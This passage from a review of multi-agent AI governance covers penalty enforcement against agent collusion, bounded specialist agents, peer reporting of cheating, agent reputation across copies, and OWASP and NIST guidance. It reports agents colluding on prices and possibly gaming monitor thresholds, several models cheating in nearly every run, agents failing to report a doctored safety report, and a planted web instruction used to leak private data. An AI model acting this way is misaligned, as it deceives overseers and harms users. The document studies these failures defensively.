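Fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, depending on the firm's record. A firm that improved for two rounds earned a credit that reduced later penalties. The Oracle was ordinary software with fixed thresholds, so no agent could persuade it to change a decision. Collusion fell in all six combinations of models.

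The result is strong evidence that enforced penalties can work where a written ban fails. It is weaker evidence that the agents stopped colluding in general, because the Oracle and the final score both relied on the same measures, market concentration and specialisation. Agents that learned to stay under the thresholds would score well even if they kept prices high in another way. The fines were effective because the agents had instructions to maximise profit. A coding agent has no profits to lose, so the company would have to take away permissions or work instead, and an agent that isn't trying to keep either might not respond.

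Pierucci and colleagues also argue that governing agents through institutions scales better than inspecting them. A group of 30 agents contains 435 pairs that might behave badly together, while the graph needs verifying only once. But verifying it requires showing that it covers every important kind of misconduct, and Muruaga's list of forbidden combinations had the same difficulty.

### Organisational principles and limited specialists

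Xian and colleagues look to the study of human organisations for advice on design, scaling and management. They call an organisational principle constructive if it raises a system's expected performance above that of a baseline principle. In one of their examples, medical diagnosis, a system can divide the work by field, like a panel of specialists, or by task, like a workflow. The panel makes it easier to choose the right expert for each case, while the workflow's predictable path makes it easier to find faults and enforce rules.

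Whether this definition of "constructive" protects safety depends on how the company measures performance. A principle that speeds up the work but weakens the monitor counts as constructive unless the measure includes what the monitor misses. Xian and colleagues present these principles as preliminary and do not test them.

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, propose building systems from specialists deliberately limited in what they can see, do or work out. A calculator is an extreme case, nearly perfect at arithmetic and useless for anything else. One practical rule is that no agent should have private data, untrusted web content and unrestricted outside communication at the same time. An agent with all three could read an instruction planted in a web page and send the private data to an attacker.

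They accept that such systems have less general capability for the same computing power, and consider the trade-off well worth it. They also warn that an orchestrator with access to everything would bring back the problem the specialists were meant to solve. It should therefore have a narrow mandate too, or there should be several orchestrators that cross-check one another.

Hyland and colleagues argue for a position and report no experiment. They acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out which limits produce which abilities. Restricting an agent's abilities is not as easy as restricting its access, because a coding agent good enough to fix difficult bugs can probably also understand how a monitor works. Kim and colleagues found that splitting up the work can also make the results worse.

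### Agents that report their peers

Ozer and colleagues put 420 agents in teams where a scripted teammate admitted in the chat that it had cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 agents told the user about the cheating in 90% of their final reports, or 97% if they had been told of an auditor, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents did so in 87%. The rates for the other five models were between 0% and 20%. One of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the chat, so its result is not evidence that it would hide cheating it knew about.

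The two Claude models also never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in nearly every run, whatever the teammate wrote. Peer reporting was therefore most common among the agents that least needed checking. If all of a company's agents ran on a model that cheats, the company might receive no reports.

Training can also change how often agents report a problem. In *Avalon-M1*, nearly every engineer agent refused to sign the doctored safety report, but the share that also reported it to the regulator fell during training from 68% to between 36% and 38%, then returned to 68%. Refusing to sign leaves the danger in place if nobody hears about it, so a company would have to test how often each new version of a model reports as well as refuses.

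Idowu and colleagues suggest rewarding agents that report misconduct. Under leniency programmes for human cartels, the first member to confess escapes punishment. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion this way. A platform could spare the first agent that reports a scheme and hands over the logs, or run dedicated agents whose reward depends on finding misconduct. Rewards would also encourage false accusations, so someone has to check each report against a record that the accuser can't edit.

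### Can a copy have a reputation?

Human institutions work partly because people care about their reputations and remain the same people after a punishment. An AI agent may exist for only one task, and a developer can easily copy it or change it slightly. Idowu and colleagues imagine a developer who changes a penalized "Model A" by 1% and releases it as "Model A.1" with a clean record. Nobody has settled how much an agent must change to count as a new one.

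Pierucci and colleagues reply that this makes formal institutions more necessary. Their design relies only on explicit penalties, since agents may lack moral commitments or any concern for reputation. This answers only part of the objection, because a suspension applied to one copy of an agent does not cover the next copy.

A better reply is to attach the record to something that lasts, such as an account, a cryptographic key or the company that runs the agent. Pierucci and colleagues describe a proposal by Tomašev and colleagues for agent economies in which identities can't be forged. The responsible company would then have a reason to fix the agent, even if the agent had no reason to change. The problem is smaller inside a single company, because the operator decides which copies run and with what permissions.

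Copying also makes records more informative in one respect, because the record of one copy can be an excellent guide to how the others will behave, which is rarely true of people. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, none of the 180 Claude Opus 5.5 agents cheated and all 180 GPT-5.6 Sol agents did. One copy's record was a less reliable guide for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which cheated in 78% of runs when the teammate was silent, 45% when the teammate had reported the problem honestly and 98% when the teammate had cheated. A useful record would therefore have to cover the model version and the conditions it worked under, and the company would have to start a new record when either changed.

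### What security guidance requires

The non-profit security group OWASP (2025) lists the ten main risks for applications built on agents. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the list includes poisoned memory, unprotected messages between agents, failures that spread from one agent to another, and "rogue agents" that act maliciously while appearing legitimate. Another entry covers people who trust agents too much. OWASP's example is polished explanations that persuaded operators to approve harmful actions, which is a good reason to show the engineer evidence as well as a summary. The list has no separate entry for evaluators that share a blind spot with the agents they grade.

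According to the law firm Pillsbury, the US standards agency NIST is exploring how companies could use existing identity and access standards to confirm which agent is acting and control what it may do. This work may lead to a demonstration. NIST took public comments on the project until April 2, 2026.

None of these documents binds a company unless a law, a regulator or a contract adopts it. OWASP's list is voluntary, and Pillsbury notes that NIST's work on agents is not regulation, though it often influences what regulators expect and buyers ask for. The protocols contain requirements, such as MCP's rule that a server must reject tokens issued for another server, but these apply only to software that claims to follow the protocol.
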